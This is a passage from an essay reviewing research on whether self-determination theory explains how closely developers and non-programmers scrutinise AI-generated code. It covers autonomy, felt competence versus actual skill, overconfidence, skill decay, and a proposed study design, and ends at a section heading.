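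Critics have also doubted the theory's claim to apply to everyone. People in cultures that put the group first might respond better to outside expectations, and manual workers might care more about pay than about autonomy. Van den Broeck and colleagues compared Western and Eastern countries on 47 relationships and found clear differences in only seven. Intrinsic motivation had stronger links with job satisfaction and work engagement in the West, for example, but the general pattern was similar. Manual and office workers differed on ten of 44 relationships, including the one between intrinsic motivation and performance, and in each case motivation mattered more for the manual workers. Averages across all jobs may therefore slightly overstate how much interest in the work affects the performance of office workers, who include most code reviewers. There was also some sign that researchers had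 been less likely to report small correlations between intrinsic motivation and performance, which would inflate the average further.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that people must have all three needs satisfied. Howard and colleagues describe a study of three samples of employees that tested which needs were necessary for well-being, meaning that people seldom did well without them. Autonomy was generally necessary, as was freedom from frustration of competence, but relatedness was not consistently necessary. Another recent study found that employees needed all three to thrive. The disagreement matters for reviewers who work mostly with agents, since agents seem poorly suited to satisfying the need for relatedness.

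Defenders of the theory can point to how widely it has been applied. Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed sixty meta-analyses that tested its principles in areas such as parenting, education and work, though Ryan is one of the theory's founders. Studies of work have covered police officers, farmers, teachers and engineers. Valovy (2025), in *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization*, has applied the theory to programmers who work with AI.

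### Dull tasks and rare signals

Much of this evidence concerns jobs as a whole, while a reviewer often has to stay attentive through one dull task. In a 1994 experiment, Deci, Eghrari, Patrick and Leone gave people an uninteresting activity. Participants received none, one or a combination of three kinds of support: a meaningful reason for doing the activity, an acknowledgement that it was boring, and language that stressed choice over control. Each kind of support led people to value the activity more and to continue it for longer in a free period afterwards, when they could have done something else.

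The participants also seemed to continue for different reasons. Among those who had received at least two kinds of support, the people who carried on most also tended to enjoy the activity and feel free while doing it. With one kind of support or none, the people who carried on most enjoyed it less and felt less free, which the researchers took as a sign of guilt or inner pressure. The experiment is encouraging about boring work, but it measured whether people continued, not how many mistakes they noticed.

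Psychologists use vigilance tasks to study how well people notice a signal that seldom comes. Bainbridge drew on this research in her account of automation, where she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens on the display. If so, better motivation will not prevent this decline in attention, and self-determination theory does little to explain it.

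Code review is easier than a vigilance task in some ways, because the code stays on the screen and a tired reviewer can take a break and reread it. But as in a vigilance task, a reviewer who reads one sound change after another is looking for something rare, and may not notice when their attention has slipped. Self-determination theory may therefore be better at predicting who intends to read every line than who is still reading carefully an hour later.

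## What the three needs predict about reviewers of AI-generated code

According to self-determination theory, people should be most inclined to read every line when reviewing lets them feel effective, act willingly and stay connected to others. AI-generated code affects all three needs, sometimes for the better. Most of the evidence comes from asking developers how it feels to work with AI, not from observing how closely they read its code.

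*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) asked 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 statements about programming from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each person rated every statement twice, once for working with AI and once for working without it.

| Statement, shortened | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I have control over the design | 4.54 | 3.38 |
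| I enter a state of deep focus | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I review other developers' pull requests | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant, and the rating for fixing bugs was practically unchanged. But respondents also agreed about as much with AI as without it that they wrote large blocks of original code from scratch, so some were presumably counting the AI's work as their own. They may have done the same with debugging, which would make the bug-fixing result less reassuring.

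For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish company that makes software for fields such as health and taxation, about a year after it introduced AI. They identified five psychological costs: uncertainty, anxiety about accountability, a heavier mental load, disrupted professional identity and a loss of meaning. When they matched these costs to the three needs, most fell under autonomy or competence, and relatedness had the least evidence.

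Alami and colleagues applied the theory after they had analysed the interviews and did not measure anyone's needs, so the match does not test the theory. Some findings could also have been matched to a different need. They put anxiety about accountability under autonomy, but an engineer who asks "Can I stand behind it?" about code he does not understand could just as well be describing a lack of competence. *'It's a spectrum'* (Wong, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used the three needs from the start to guide interviews with 31 American developers, but it studied wellbeing rather than the quality of reviews.

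### Control over how the code gets written

Programmers have usually had some freedom in how to build software, even when somebody else decides what to build. Valovy calls this "implementation autonomy". A reviewer of an agent's pull request sees the implementation choices only after the agent has made them. A software architect at the Danish company described himself as "just a prompt monkey", and an engineer there said the final product felt like something he hadn't made.

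People may give up this kind of control willingly, though. An engineer who is glad to let an agent write another data-entry form has less control over the design but has not lost any autonomy. The fall in the control rating therefore does not show how many of the people Mali and colleagues surveyed felt thwarted. The theory predicts that people will review code less well when a manager makes them use agents than when they choose to use them.

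It can be hard to say which of these is happening. The Danish company encouraged its staff to use AI without requiring it, but it also had them assess themselves on a five-level "maturity" scale, with work by agents at the top. A senior manager described moving up the levels as progress. An engineer said the company was "pushing" staff towards a certain level, and a test manager thought fear was motivating people to use AI.

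Staff who had some say over their work often used that freedom to check code more thoroughly. Some delegated only simpler tasks to the agent, read its plan and changes, or deliberately slowed down. Alami and colleagues point out that some of these habits depend on discretion over how to work. Autonomy may therefore improve reviews both by motivating reviewers to read closely and by permitting them to take the time.

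### Feeling able to judge the code

AI can make a person feel better at building software but worse at judging it. For *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complex Software System Developers' Work*, Schadow, Gerling and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers with questions based on the three needs. The developers' strongest reason for using AI was to make up for skills they lacked. One said it helped "immensely" when they worked in a less familiar programming language.

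Reviewing code probably gives people fewer chances to feel effective than writing it does. A programmer who writes a function can watch it work, but a reviewer who approves a sound change sees nothing happen. A reviewer's most obvious success is catching a serious fault, which should become rarer as agents improve. Better agents could therefore make reviewing less rewarding even as the code becomes safer.

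Valovy argues that developers regain a sense of competence at a higher level of abstraction, and quotes a participant who now finds it in using what a team of agents "knows". That may well keep developers motivated, but someone who takes pride in directing agents may not want to read their code line by line.

People whose job has always been to check things may adapt more easily. A test engineer at the Danish company enjoyed using AI to find gaps in her tests. All ten software engineers in the study described a disruption to their professional identity, but only one of the other eleven participants did.

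The most detailed account of people losing confidence in their own judgement is about students. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied 43 students at the University of Victoria who designed and built a web application in teams over a semester and were encouraged to use AI. Twenty had no web development experience. In focus groups, some described accepting code they could not evaluate, getting stuck on its bugs and then relying on AI to fix those too. When the moderator asked what students did with information they could not check, one answered, "Cross your fingers". The same student said of their team, "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did."

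Some of these students also stopped caring about the project. Cassee and colleagues suggest that the deadlines undermined their sense of autonomy and that working with an AI that seemed to know more than they did undermined their sense of competence. Students who no longer cared had little reason to rebuild their understanding of the code. This fits the theory well, but Cassee and colleagues chose the theory after developing their themes, and they did not use a validated measure of motivation. Some students also found the project purposeless, which could have put them off even without AI.

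One student does not fit the pattern. They called four months of prompting "pointless", which sounds like lost motivation, but also reported reviewing all the AI's code and making sure they understood it. They had already used much the same technology in a work placement. This is one person's account, but it suggests that people who can read code easily may keep reading it without much enthusiasm.

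Other students regained their judgement after the teachers relaxed the deadlines and gave a lecture and a lab on working with AI. One team's project had failed badly after its members accepted whatever the AI produced. They then spent three hours watching tutorials on their software framework and concluded that the AI could not handle it without more guidance. Before the tutorials, they probably could not have recognised the AI's mistakes however hard they looked.

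### Reviewing without a colleague

When a colleague has written the code, a review is partly a conversation. The reviewer might teach the author something or return a favour. Reviewing an agent's code involves less of this. One developer in the study by Schadow and colleagues asked AI questions they would once have asked colleagues, and said this made life "easier and lonelier".

Relatedness may matter more for reviewing than for most programming work. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) found that among developers working from home during the pandemic, relatedness predicted how productive they were in meetings and in reviewing, but not in coding, fixing bugs, testing or learning. The paper suggests this is because reviewing and meetings usually involve other people.

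It is unclear what this implies for code written by agents. Reviewers might do worse because they miss the contact with an author. Or reviewing might become a solitary activity like coding, and relatedness would no longer matter much. The study looked at productivity, which is not the same as catching faults.

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI partners more directly. In this small experiment, 19 developers worked on a programming task, some in pairs and others alone with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The researchers identified episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge, and distinguished developers who understood what they were told from those who accepted it on trust. Successful episodes were about as frequent in both settings, and Copilot sometimes reminded developers of details they might have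 missed, such as a step for saving changes to a database. But developers tended to accept Copilot's suggestions with less scrutiny than a human partner's.

This fits the idea that working with another person encourages people to pay attention, but there are simpler explanations. It may be easier to question a partner who is already explaining their reasoning, or people may have thought the tool was more reliable than a partner. The study did not measure relatedness, and it used an early version of Copilot that suggested code while the programmer worked, so it is weak evidence about how people review an agent's finished change.

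Freelancers may have the fewest colleagues to turn to. The position paper *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that staff engineers have employer-funded training and a culture of code review that help them build judgement, while freelance programmers have far less of either. Clients increasingly generate a first version with AI and hire a freelancer to correct it. Part of the paper's argument rests on interviews that Rajpal has not yet published. It seems plausible that a freelancer who repairs a stranger's code for a few hours and then moves on feels little connection to the people who will use it.

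Evidence is weaker for relatedness than for the other two needs, partly because researchers have asked about it less. Cassee and colleagues did not cover it in their focus groups. An engineer at the Danish company said the firm trusted its staff to act as "gatekeepers". Alami and colleagues interpret this trust as isolating, because people had to decide what was acceptable without clear rules. The trust might also have made them check harder, to avoid letting their colleagues down.

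### Whether motivation predicts how people use AI

These studies mostly examine how AI affects people's needs. In *Motivations for Using AI Tools in an Introductory Programming Class*, Varone, Fudge and colleagues (2026) instead examined whether people's motivation predicts how they use AI. They expected students who enjoyed learning to program to avoid AI, and students with extrinsic reasons, such as a good grade, to use it as a shortcut. They analysed motivation questionnaires from 26 students not majoring in computer science, and counted each student's sessions with a chatbot made for the course.

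They found the opposite. Students had 39% fewer sessions for each additional point of extrinsic motivation on a seven-point scale and 25% more for each additional point of intrinsic motivation, although the second result was only marginally significant.

One explanation is that a count of AI sessions combines requests to explain a concept with requests to do the homework. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the requests were for solutions and about a third were for help with understanding. Students who mostly asked for solutions tended to get lower midterm marks, while those who mostly asked for explanations tended to get higher ones. Motivation was related to the type of request in the expected direction, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

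The study is also a poor test of the theory because its extrinsic score combined outside pressure and guilt with identified regulation, which is a form of autonomous motivation. The study therefore did not really compare autonomous with controlled motivation. The researchers also could not see whether students used other chatbots.

The study's most useful result for research on reviewers may be that how much students said they used AI was almost uncorrelated with how much they used the course chatbot (0.09). One student reported never using AI but had logged several chatbot sessions. This mismatch is a good reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they read, though some of it may come from students using other tools.

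### Four reviewers

The theory is easier to test if it makes different predictions for different people. The four invented reviewers below all check pull requests from agents.

| Reviewer | Likely state of the needs | Predicted scrutiny after six months | What should increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer of a module they chose | All three mostly met | High, even when nobody is watching | Still writing some of the code |
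| Engineer with an assigned queue and a speed target | Autonomy thwarted | Low, because only speed counts | Removing the target, even if the queue stays the same |
| Freelancer correcting a client's AI-generated code | Little relatedness, some autonomy | Only as high as the client can check | A lasting role and feedback from users |
| Junior in an unfamiliar codebase | Competence thwarted | Falling after a keen start | Teaching, then more choice |

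Maintainers may have the most to lose, although they look like the safest case. In the survey by Mali and colleagues, programmers with at least five years' experience rated working with AI 0.64 points lower than working without it, on average across all 26 statements. The difference was 0.10 for less experienced programmers, but there were only 14 of them and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Maintainers who chose a module because they enjoyed writing it could become much less motivated once agents do the writing, while those who chose it because they care about its users have as much reason to read the code as before.

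The theory predicts that the target set for the engineer with the queue does more harm than its time pressure alone would, because it gives the engineer a reason to finish reviews but no reason to find problems. A developer in the study by Schadow and colleagues said that coworkers now wonder after a day or two why something isn't finished. An engineer with such a target could be as skilled as the maintainer and still miss far more.

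Freelancers can often choose their clients and hours, a kind of autonomy that many employees lack. But if the client only checks that the program runs, a freelancer who works mainly for the fee has little reason to look for faults that will appear a month later. The freelancer may also lack the knowledge to recognise them. Someone hired for a day to correct the wholesaler's billing program is unlikely to learn that the firm rounds tax once per invoice.

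Noll and Razzak (2017), in *Motivation and Autonomy in Global Software Development*, studied two distributed software teams and hypothesized that autonomy does not motivate people unless they are sufficiently competent. If that is right, letting juniors choose what to review will do little to motivate those who cannot yet judge the code.

### Workload, accountability and pay

Workload could explain much of the same behaviour without reference to psychological needs. For example, the overloaded reviewers in the study by He and colleagues may have approved the extra changes without comment because they had limited time, which would lead people to do this whether or not they felt autonomous.

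Changing the engineer's queue and speed target separately would help tell the two explanations apart. If managers halve the queue but keep the speed target, a simple workload account predicts that scrutiny will recover, while self-determination theory predicts only a partial recovery. If they remove the target but keep the number of reviews the same, self-determination theory predicts an improvement and the workload account predicts little change. The changes to the students' course cannot separate these explanations, because relaxed deadlines both reduced the workload and gave students more control, and the lecture and lab came at about the same time.

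Accountability is a rival explanation that is harder to reconcile with the theory. At the Danish company, it made people anxious, but it also made them check the code. One engineer said he had to go through the AI's output "line by line" because he was accountable for it. Another said the work would be a lot faster if they weren't responsible for the code. Alami and colleagues classify this anxiety as a sign of thwarted autonomy, which should weaken motivation, yet these engineers gave some of the clearest descriptions of close reading in any of the interviews.

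A defender of the theory could reply that an engineer who reads every line because patients need reliable software will keep it up longer than one who fears blame. The interviews took place at a single stage of the company's adoption of AI, so they cannot show whether this happens. Seven of the ten software engineers described a heavier mental load, and one, asked how he dealt with it, said, "I don't. I just keep going."

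The company may also be unusual. It works under strict quality rules, and 19 of the 21 participants had at least ten years' experience in the industry. They volunteered through the director of its AI programme, who knew which employees had taken part, so people who skimmed their reviews had some reason not to admit it. Accountability might have less effect at a firm where nobody traces faults back to the reviewer.

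Pay probably matters most for freelancers. Rajpal reports that clients pay less for correcting AI output than they used to for original work. The same happened to translators who correct machine translations, even though fixing a fluent but inaccurate text can take more care than translating it from scratch. Suppose a freelancer gets a fixed €100 to correct some code. Skimming it in two hours earns €50 an hour, and reading it properly in four earns €25. A freelancer who skims may be motivated but unable to afford the extra two hours.

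Pay is less useful for explaining differences between salaried reviewers, who usually earn the same whether they skim the code or read it carefully. In a 2025 Stack Overflow survey, developers ranked autonomy and trust as their top need at work, meaningful problem-solving second and competitive pay third. This somewhat supports the theory's emphasis on autonomy, but the things developers want from a job may not make them more careful at it.

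Workload currently looks like the best predictor of whether a reviewer will read a given change closely, because the evidence for it comes from observed behavior rather than self-reports. The evidence for accountability is promising but comes from a few interviews. Self-determination theory may be more useful for predicting which reviewers with the same workload and responsibilities will keep reading closely, but none of these studies held those two factors constant.

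### A test that could separate the explanations

None of these studies measured reviewers' needs first and then counted the faults they caught. A study that did could start with 200 developers who already review agents' code. They would complete a questionnaire on how far each need is satisfied and how far it is frustrated, with separate scores for pressure, guilt and endorsed values. They would also take an untimed test of review skill.

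Over the next six months, the researchers would add 24 faulty changes to each person's queue, about one a week. They would match the faults for difficulty and give everyone the same number of similarly sized changes to review. They would also record each reviewer's pay and what happens to reviewers who let a fault through. The reviewers would have to agree to this in advance, which might make them more alert at first. The firms would need to stop any planted fault from reaching users.

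With 24 faults per person, chance alone could easily move an individual's catch rate by ten percentage points, so the study would be more useful for comparing groups than for assessing any one reviewer. If reviewers' true catch rates typically differed from the average by about 15 points, comparing the 100 people with the highest need satisfaction to the 100 with the lowest would have about an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point gap.

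A gap between reviewers with met and unmet needs might only reflect skill, so the researchers would have to compare people with similar scores on the initial skill test. If the gap disappeared, the questionnaire had mostly measured skill. If it remained, the researchers could ask people to look again at the code where they had missed faults. According to the theory, reviewers with unmet needs missed faults because they didn't inspect the code carefully, so they should find many of them on the second look.

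Questionnaires may not be enough to measure the needs. The students studied by Cassee and colleagues described a loss of judgement in focus groups and in answers to open questions, but their multiple-choice answers showed little sign of it. Nearly all of them chose answers saying that AI had saved time or helped them reach their goals. A short interview every month or two would help catch similar changes in reviewers.

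To find out whether meeting reviewers' needs causes them to catch more faults, the researchers would also have to assign reviewers to groups at random. They could let one group choose which part of the codebase to review and assign parts to a second group, with both groups doing the same number of reviews. Reviewers with a choice might pick easier code, so the planted faults would have to be in changes that both groups review. A third group, with assigned parts but half as many changes to review, would show whether giving reviewers more choice helps as much as giving them less to review.

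## Feeling competent and being able to find errors

Self-determination theory holds that people need to feel effective. A firm that relies on human review also needs them to be able to find errors. People who feel effective at their work usually are, but AI could change that. A programmer who finishes more work with an agent's help has reason to feel more effective, even while losing the practice that maintains review skill.

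Suppose a reviewer used to inspect 60% of faulty changes carefully and recognise the fault in half of those, catching 30 of every 100. After a year of successful work with agents, the reviewer feels more capable, takes more interest and carefully inspects 75%, but recognises the fault in only 36% of those, catching 27. A manager who surveyed motivation would see an improvement even though the reviewer now catches fewer faults.

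Feeling competent could also make people inspect less. The theory predicts that people who feel able will put in more effort, but people also use their sense of understanding to decide when to stop reading. A reviewer who wrongly believes after two minutes that a change makes sense has little reason to keep reading.

### Whether AI makes people feel more competent

The evidence for this half of the worry is fairly weak. Shao, Wilson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 206 engineering students at an American university who used chatbots, in *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education*. Of the three needs, students reported the most benefit for competence, meaning relief from feeling inadequate. But the average was only 3.02 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so students were on average neutral about whether chatbots had helped. Autonomy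 averaged 2.96 and relatedness 2.52.

Students who felt more inadequate in their courses reported more relief, and those more confident about handling academic work reported less. If some students felt inadequate because they did not understand the material, a chatbot might have relieved the feeling without improving their understanding, or it might equally have taught them the material. The researchers did not test anyone's skill, so they could not tell which happened.

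Doing better work with AI does not always make people more motivated, either. Fan describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned or on their intrinsic motivation.

People might also mistake a task that feels easy for one they are good at. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 novice computer science students read six short pieces of Java code, three of them with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated and the student pressed a button. People respond to such signals more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention. With AI, the students responded 11.2% more slowly overall. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz afterwards, without the chatbot. Yet their ratings of workload and difficulty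 did not differ significantly with and without AI.

White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra effort. That is plausible, though a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest difference in ratings, and the slower responses might partly reflect closer engagement with the code. It is also unclear whether the extra effort helped. Average quiz scores were 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it, and students got full marks about half the time, which left little room for a difference to appear. The questionnaires were mainly about effort and difficulty, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about how competent the students felt.

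### Wrong but confident

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) provides better evidence that programmers can misjudge code without feeling unsure. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, saw short functions with assertions that AI had written. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a function's result and raises an error if it is not. The programmers judged whether each assertion was correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

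Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 whether they were right or wrong. Since about half of the assertions were incorrect, roughly 41% of the ones they accepted would have been wrong.

One function took two lists and returned the items they shared, listing each item once. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable, but it required any item that appeared twice in the first list to appear twice in the result, so it would have rejected a correct answer. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed the problem.

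Written explanations did not help overall. Participants judged less accurately when an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions than when it was exact, but they were more confident than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99). An agent's vague description of its own pull request might affect a reviewer the same way.

Participants who correctly rejected a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. This fits the idea that a false sense of understanding makes people stop checking early, although people who suspect a fault may also spend extra time confirming it.

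The study does not show that AI caused the overconfidence, because it included no human-written assertions for comparison. Confidence in a single answer is also narrower than feeling competent at one's job. But participants felt about as sure when they were wrong as when they were right, which is a problem for a firm that expects reviewers to ask for help when a review is beyond their ability.

### What people know about their own understanding

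Other experiments suggest that people do sense some of what they have missed. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java code by hand and another with a chat assistant. Participants only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted four errors in each participant's own two pieces of code and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them.

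| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error | Markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

Someone reviewing an agent's pull request is often in the situation described in the last row. The advantage of handwritten code may be smaller in real reviews than it was here. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they had written with AI. Remembering the original can help a reviewer notice that a line has been changed, but not find a mistake that was there from the start.

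Before learning that they would have to look for errors, participants rated how well they understood the code they had produced. Of the 33 whose ratings were available, 12 said they understood their handwritten code better, 3 said the reverse and 18 gave both pieces the same rating. The tasks were small, so some of those 18 may have understood both pieces equally well. Each extra point of self-rated understanding went with about 20% less time per error, and each extra point of self-rated programming ability with about a third less. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, by contrast, neither experience nor Python expertise predicted accuracy.

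In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent group built more accurate websites but scored much lower on questions about their own code. They also rated their understanding lower, and students' ratings correlated with their scores. In the Trio experiment, participants who worked without AI likewise rated their learning higher than those who used it did.

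These results count against the strongest version of the worry, that people feel they understand more when they understand less. But noticing that they understood less did not make the students want to understand more. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, and one rarely reviewed its edits despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), an experiment with GitHub Copilot, one participant's code passed all 13 tests, but the participant scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension and said Copilot had helped with understanding "just a little bit, not much".

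The experiments may have produced different results because they measured different kinds of self-knowledge. People seem to know roughly how well they understand a program they have worked on, but they seem much less able to tell whether a particular judgement they make about unfamiliar code is right. Reviewers need the second kind to decide which changes to check again.

### Skill that fades unnoticed

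None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether they notice a skill fading. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argued in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that experts who use AI may not notice. Someone who gives up an activity knows they are out of practice, but a surgeon who works with an AI assistant is still operating. The operations still go well, so the surgeon may never wonder how they would go without the assistant.

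Casner and colleagues studied pilots who had trained to fly by hand but spent most of their careers using a lot of automation. The pilots were rusty at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft, but had largely kept these skills. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. If code review is similar, reviewers might keep the routines of the job, such as reading each file in turn and commenting on names, while getting worse at seeing why a change will fail.

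Macnamara and colleagues made a theoretical argument without new data, and at the time they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Researchers have since studied the skills themselves, but there is still no good evidence on whether experts notice losing them. To find out, researchers could ask people to estimate their own scores in each round of a long-term skill test. If the scores fell further than the estimates, people would have missed some of the loss.

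In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, and 28% felt that their skills were eroding. The rest may have kept their skills or may not have noticed losing them. But 93% of all respondents agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards.

### Careful reading, authorship and convention

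Only a quarter of the respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. All but one respondent had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Respondents who said they read more carefully reported accepting such code less often (rank correlation of −0.53). Some might have overstated their care and understated their bugs to appear conscientious, which would exaggerate the relationship. But careless readers can't report bugs they never learn about, which would make the relationship look weaker.

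Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application with their own AI tools. Midway through, they asked each one to explain, fix or change part of it. Three who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Two others had typed very little but were just as fast, because their teams' shared instructions had made the agent use structures they already knew. Three developers could not find the relevant code.

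Latif and colleagues conclude that people understood code if they had written it, had read it deliberately or if it followed shared conventions, regardless of seniority. Their data only partly support this. An intern who had written the critical code was among the quickest to find it, but all three people who could not find theirs were juniors. In the survey, only about one in ten people with up to seven years' experience read every line thoroughly, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. So experience seems to matter for how closely people read code, even if it does not guarantee that they understand a particular program.

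The result about shared conventions is encouraging for reviewers, who mostly judge code they did not write. But an agent at the wholesaler could put the tax calculation in the expected file, follow the house style and still round the tax in the wrong place. A reviewer who found the file immediately might feel familiar with the code and approve it despite the error.

### When reviewers learn that they were wrong

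A defender of self-determination theory could reply that honest feedback keeps people's sense of competence in line with their actual skill. As Shao and colleagues describe the theory, suitable challenges, clear structure and informative feedback support competence. Reviewers who kept missing faults and were told about it would soon stop feeling effective. On this view, felt competence and skill differ mainly when people do not find out how well they are doing.

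When people build software with an agent, a working result can be weak evidence of their own ability. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who knew more about web programming built more accurate websites with the limited chatbot, but not with the agent.

Reviewers have a similar problem, because most of the changes they approve are sound. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes are faulty. One reviewer catches five of the faults, another catches two, and both approve everything else. About 95% of the first reviewer's approvals are sound, compared with 92% of the second's. If the team traces one in three missed faults back to its review, the first reviewer hears about one or two mistakes and the second about two or three. The first catches two and a half times as many faults, but neither could easily tell this from experience.

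Reviewers get more useful feedback when a team traces an incident to the change that caused it, or when a second reviewer finds something the first one missed. Questions from colleagues can also expose a gap in a developer's understanding. One of Latif and colleagues' respondents had submitted code written mostly by AI, realised during code review that they could not explain its structure, and had to relearn it.

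People who write code by hand get feedback sooner, and five participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues thought that their mistakes while programming had later helped them find the planted errors. But passing tests can make people less likely to find errors, and another participant described checking AI-generated code as "tests pass, zap, done".

A reviewer who learns from honest feedback that they miss half the faults will probably feel less competent, and the theory predicts that they will then be less motivated to review. A team might have to choose between overconfident reviewers and reviewers who know their limits but find the work discouraging. It can avoid this choice if reviewers have a realistic chance to improve. The University of Victoria students who watched three hours of tutorials after their project failed had clear evidence that something was wrong and time to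 learn what it was.

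## Reviewers who are not developers

The students who recovered by watching tutorials were already taking a course on building software. Many people who now accept AI-generated code have other jobs and no plans to learn programming. A marketer asks an AI to analyse last year's sales, a designer has an agent build a web app, and a manager approves a tool that a colleague made over a weekend. Vibe coding means describing the software you want in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) found accounts of analysts and policy staff building automations and public-facing forms without their IT departments. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, 78% of the 144 sources that discussed who uses vibe coding described it as something for novices or non-programmers.

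Non-developers have no programming skill to lose, and being motivated to find faults does not enable them to read code. If only a programmer could recognise a fault, a non-developer has almost no chance of catching it, even after inspecting every line.

Reviewers who are not developers could lose skills in their own fields, as the accountants in Rinta-Kahila's study did. An accountant who leaves invoicing to an agent for years might also get worse at noticing a wrong invoice.

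Feng, Santos and Damevski (2026), in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, distinguish between being able to generate something that looks like software (access) and being able to inspect, evaluate, integrate, maintain and govern it (control). They argue that AI gives many more people access but may leave control with those who understand the code or own the infrastructure it depends on. Their argument is based on one panel of experts, and nobody has measured how much control different people have.

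Someone can also have only part of this control. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) quotes an online post about a designer who used AI to build a whole web app. The code was such a mess that the company hired a freelancer, who deleted more than 90 of the 100 files. The story is second-hand and does not mention how well the app worked. The designer may have been an excellent judge of how the app looked and behaved but still unable to maintain it.

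### Marketers who were told to look for mistakes

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether business professionals could find mistakes in an AI's work without reading its code. Its ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had degrees and used marketing data at least monthly, but none had worked in programming or data science.

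Each participant judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical television company. An AI model, Llama 3.1, had written and run the code, then described its methods and results in plain language. The researchers corrected the descriptions where they did not match the code. Participants saw only these descriptions, so their task was to find flaws in the approach. The table gives some examples.

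| What the AI had to do | A flaw in its analysis | What could help someone notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model to predict sales | Reported accuracy as a "mean squared error" of about 134 million, which is hard to interpret | Technical knowledge or general critical thinking |
| Find the conditions that maximise sales | Treated a competitor's online advertising as something the company could adjust | Marketing knowledge |
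| Estimate sales at prices from $800 to $1,200 | Tried only $1,000 | Technical knowledge or general critical thinking |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignored holidays | Marketing knowledge |
| Estimate the effect of more discounts | Assumed that each extra discount helps as much as the last | Technical or marketing knowledge |

The researchers took several steps to make participants careful. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before criticising them. They earned $8, and the three who did best received another $6.

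The participants did not catch any flaw consistently. Only one person spotted many of the flaws, and everyone missed some of the serious ones. Most participants failed to notice that the AI had ignored seasonal effects when explaining peaks in sales, though a marketer could think of holidays without knowing statistics. Nobody objected when the AI searched for the best strategy only among those within the range the company had already tried, which ruled out, for example, spending more on advertising than it ever had.

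The participants could sometimes criticise technical work. Of the 79 flaws they identified, 72% involved technical content. But they were better at noticing a stated error than an omission, and some of their objections were wrong. One manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing its model than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

Virk and Liu then tried to find out why people missed so much. The AI's decisions may have been hard to pick out of a paragraph, or participants may have been unable to imagine what else it might have done. In a second study, 18 people with similar backgrounds each judged four analyses laid out as separate steps, and four that also listed two alternatives for each decision.

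Showing the steps substantially affected detection of only one flaw, the pricing analysis's use of a single price. Eight of nine people who saw the steps noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first study. When people also saw the alternatives, only four of nine did. Either gap could easily be due to chance with groups this small, and the second study also used newly generated analyses.

People who saw the alternatives found the most flaws in four of the eight tasks, but in three others they found fewer than people who saw only the steps. Virk and Liu suspect that the alternatives prompted more thought in some cases and overwhelmed people with technical detail in others.

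### Whether they failed to look or failed to see

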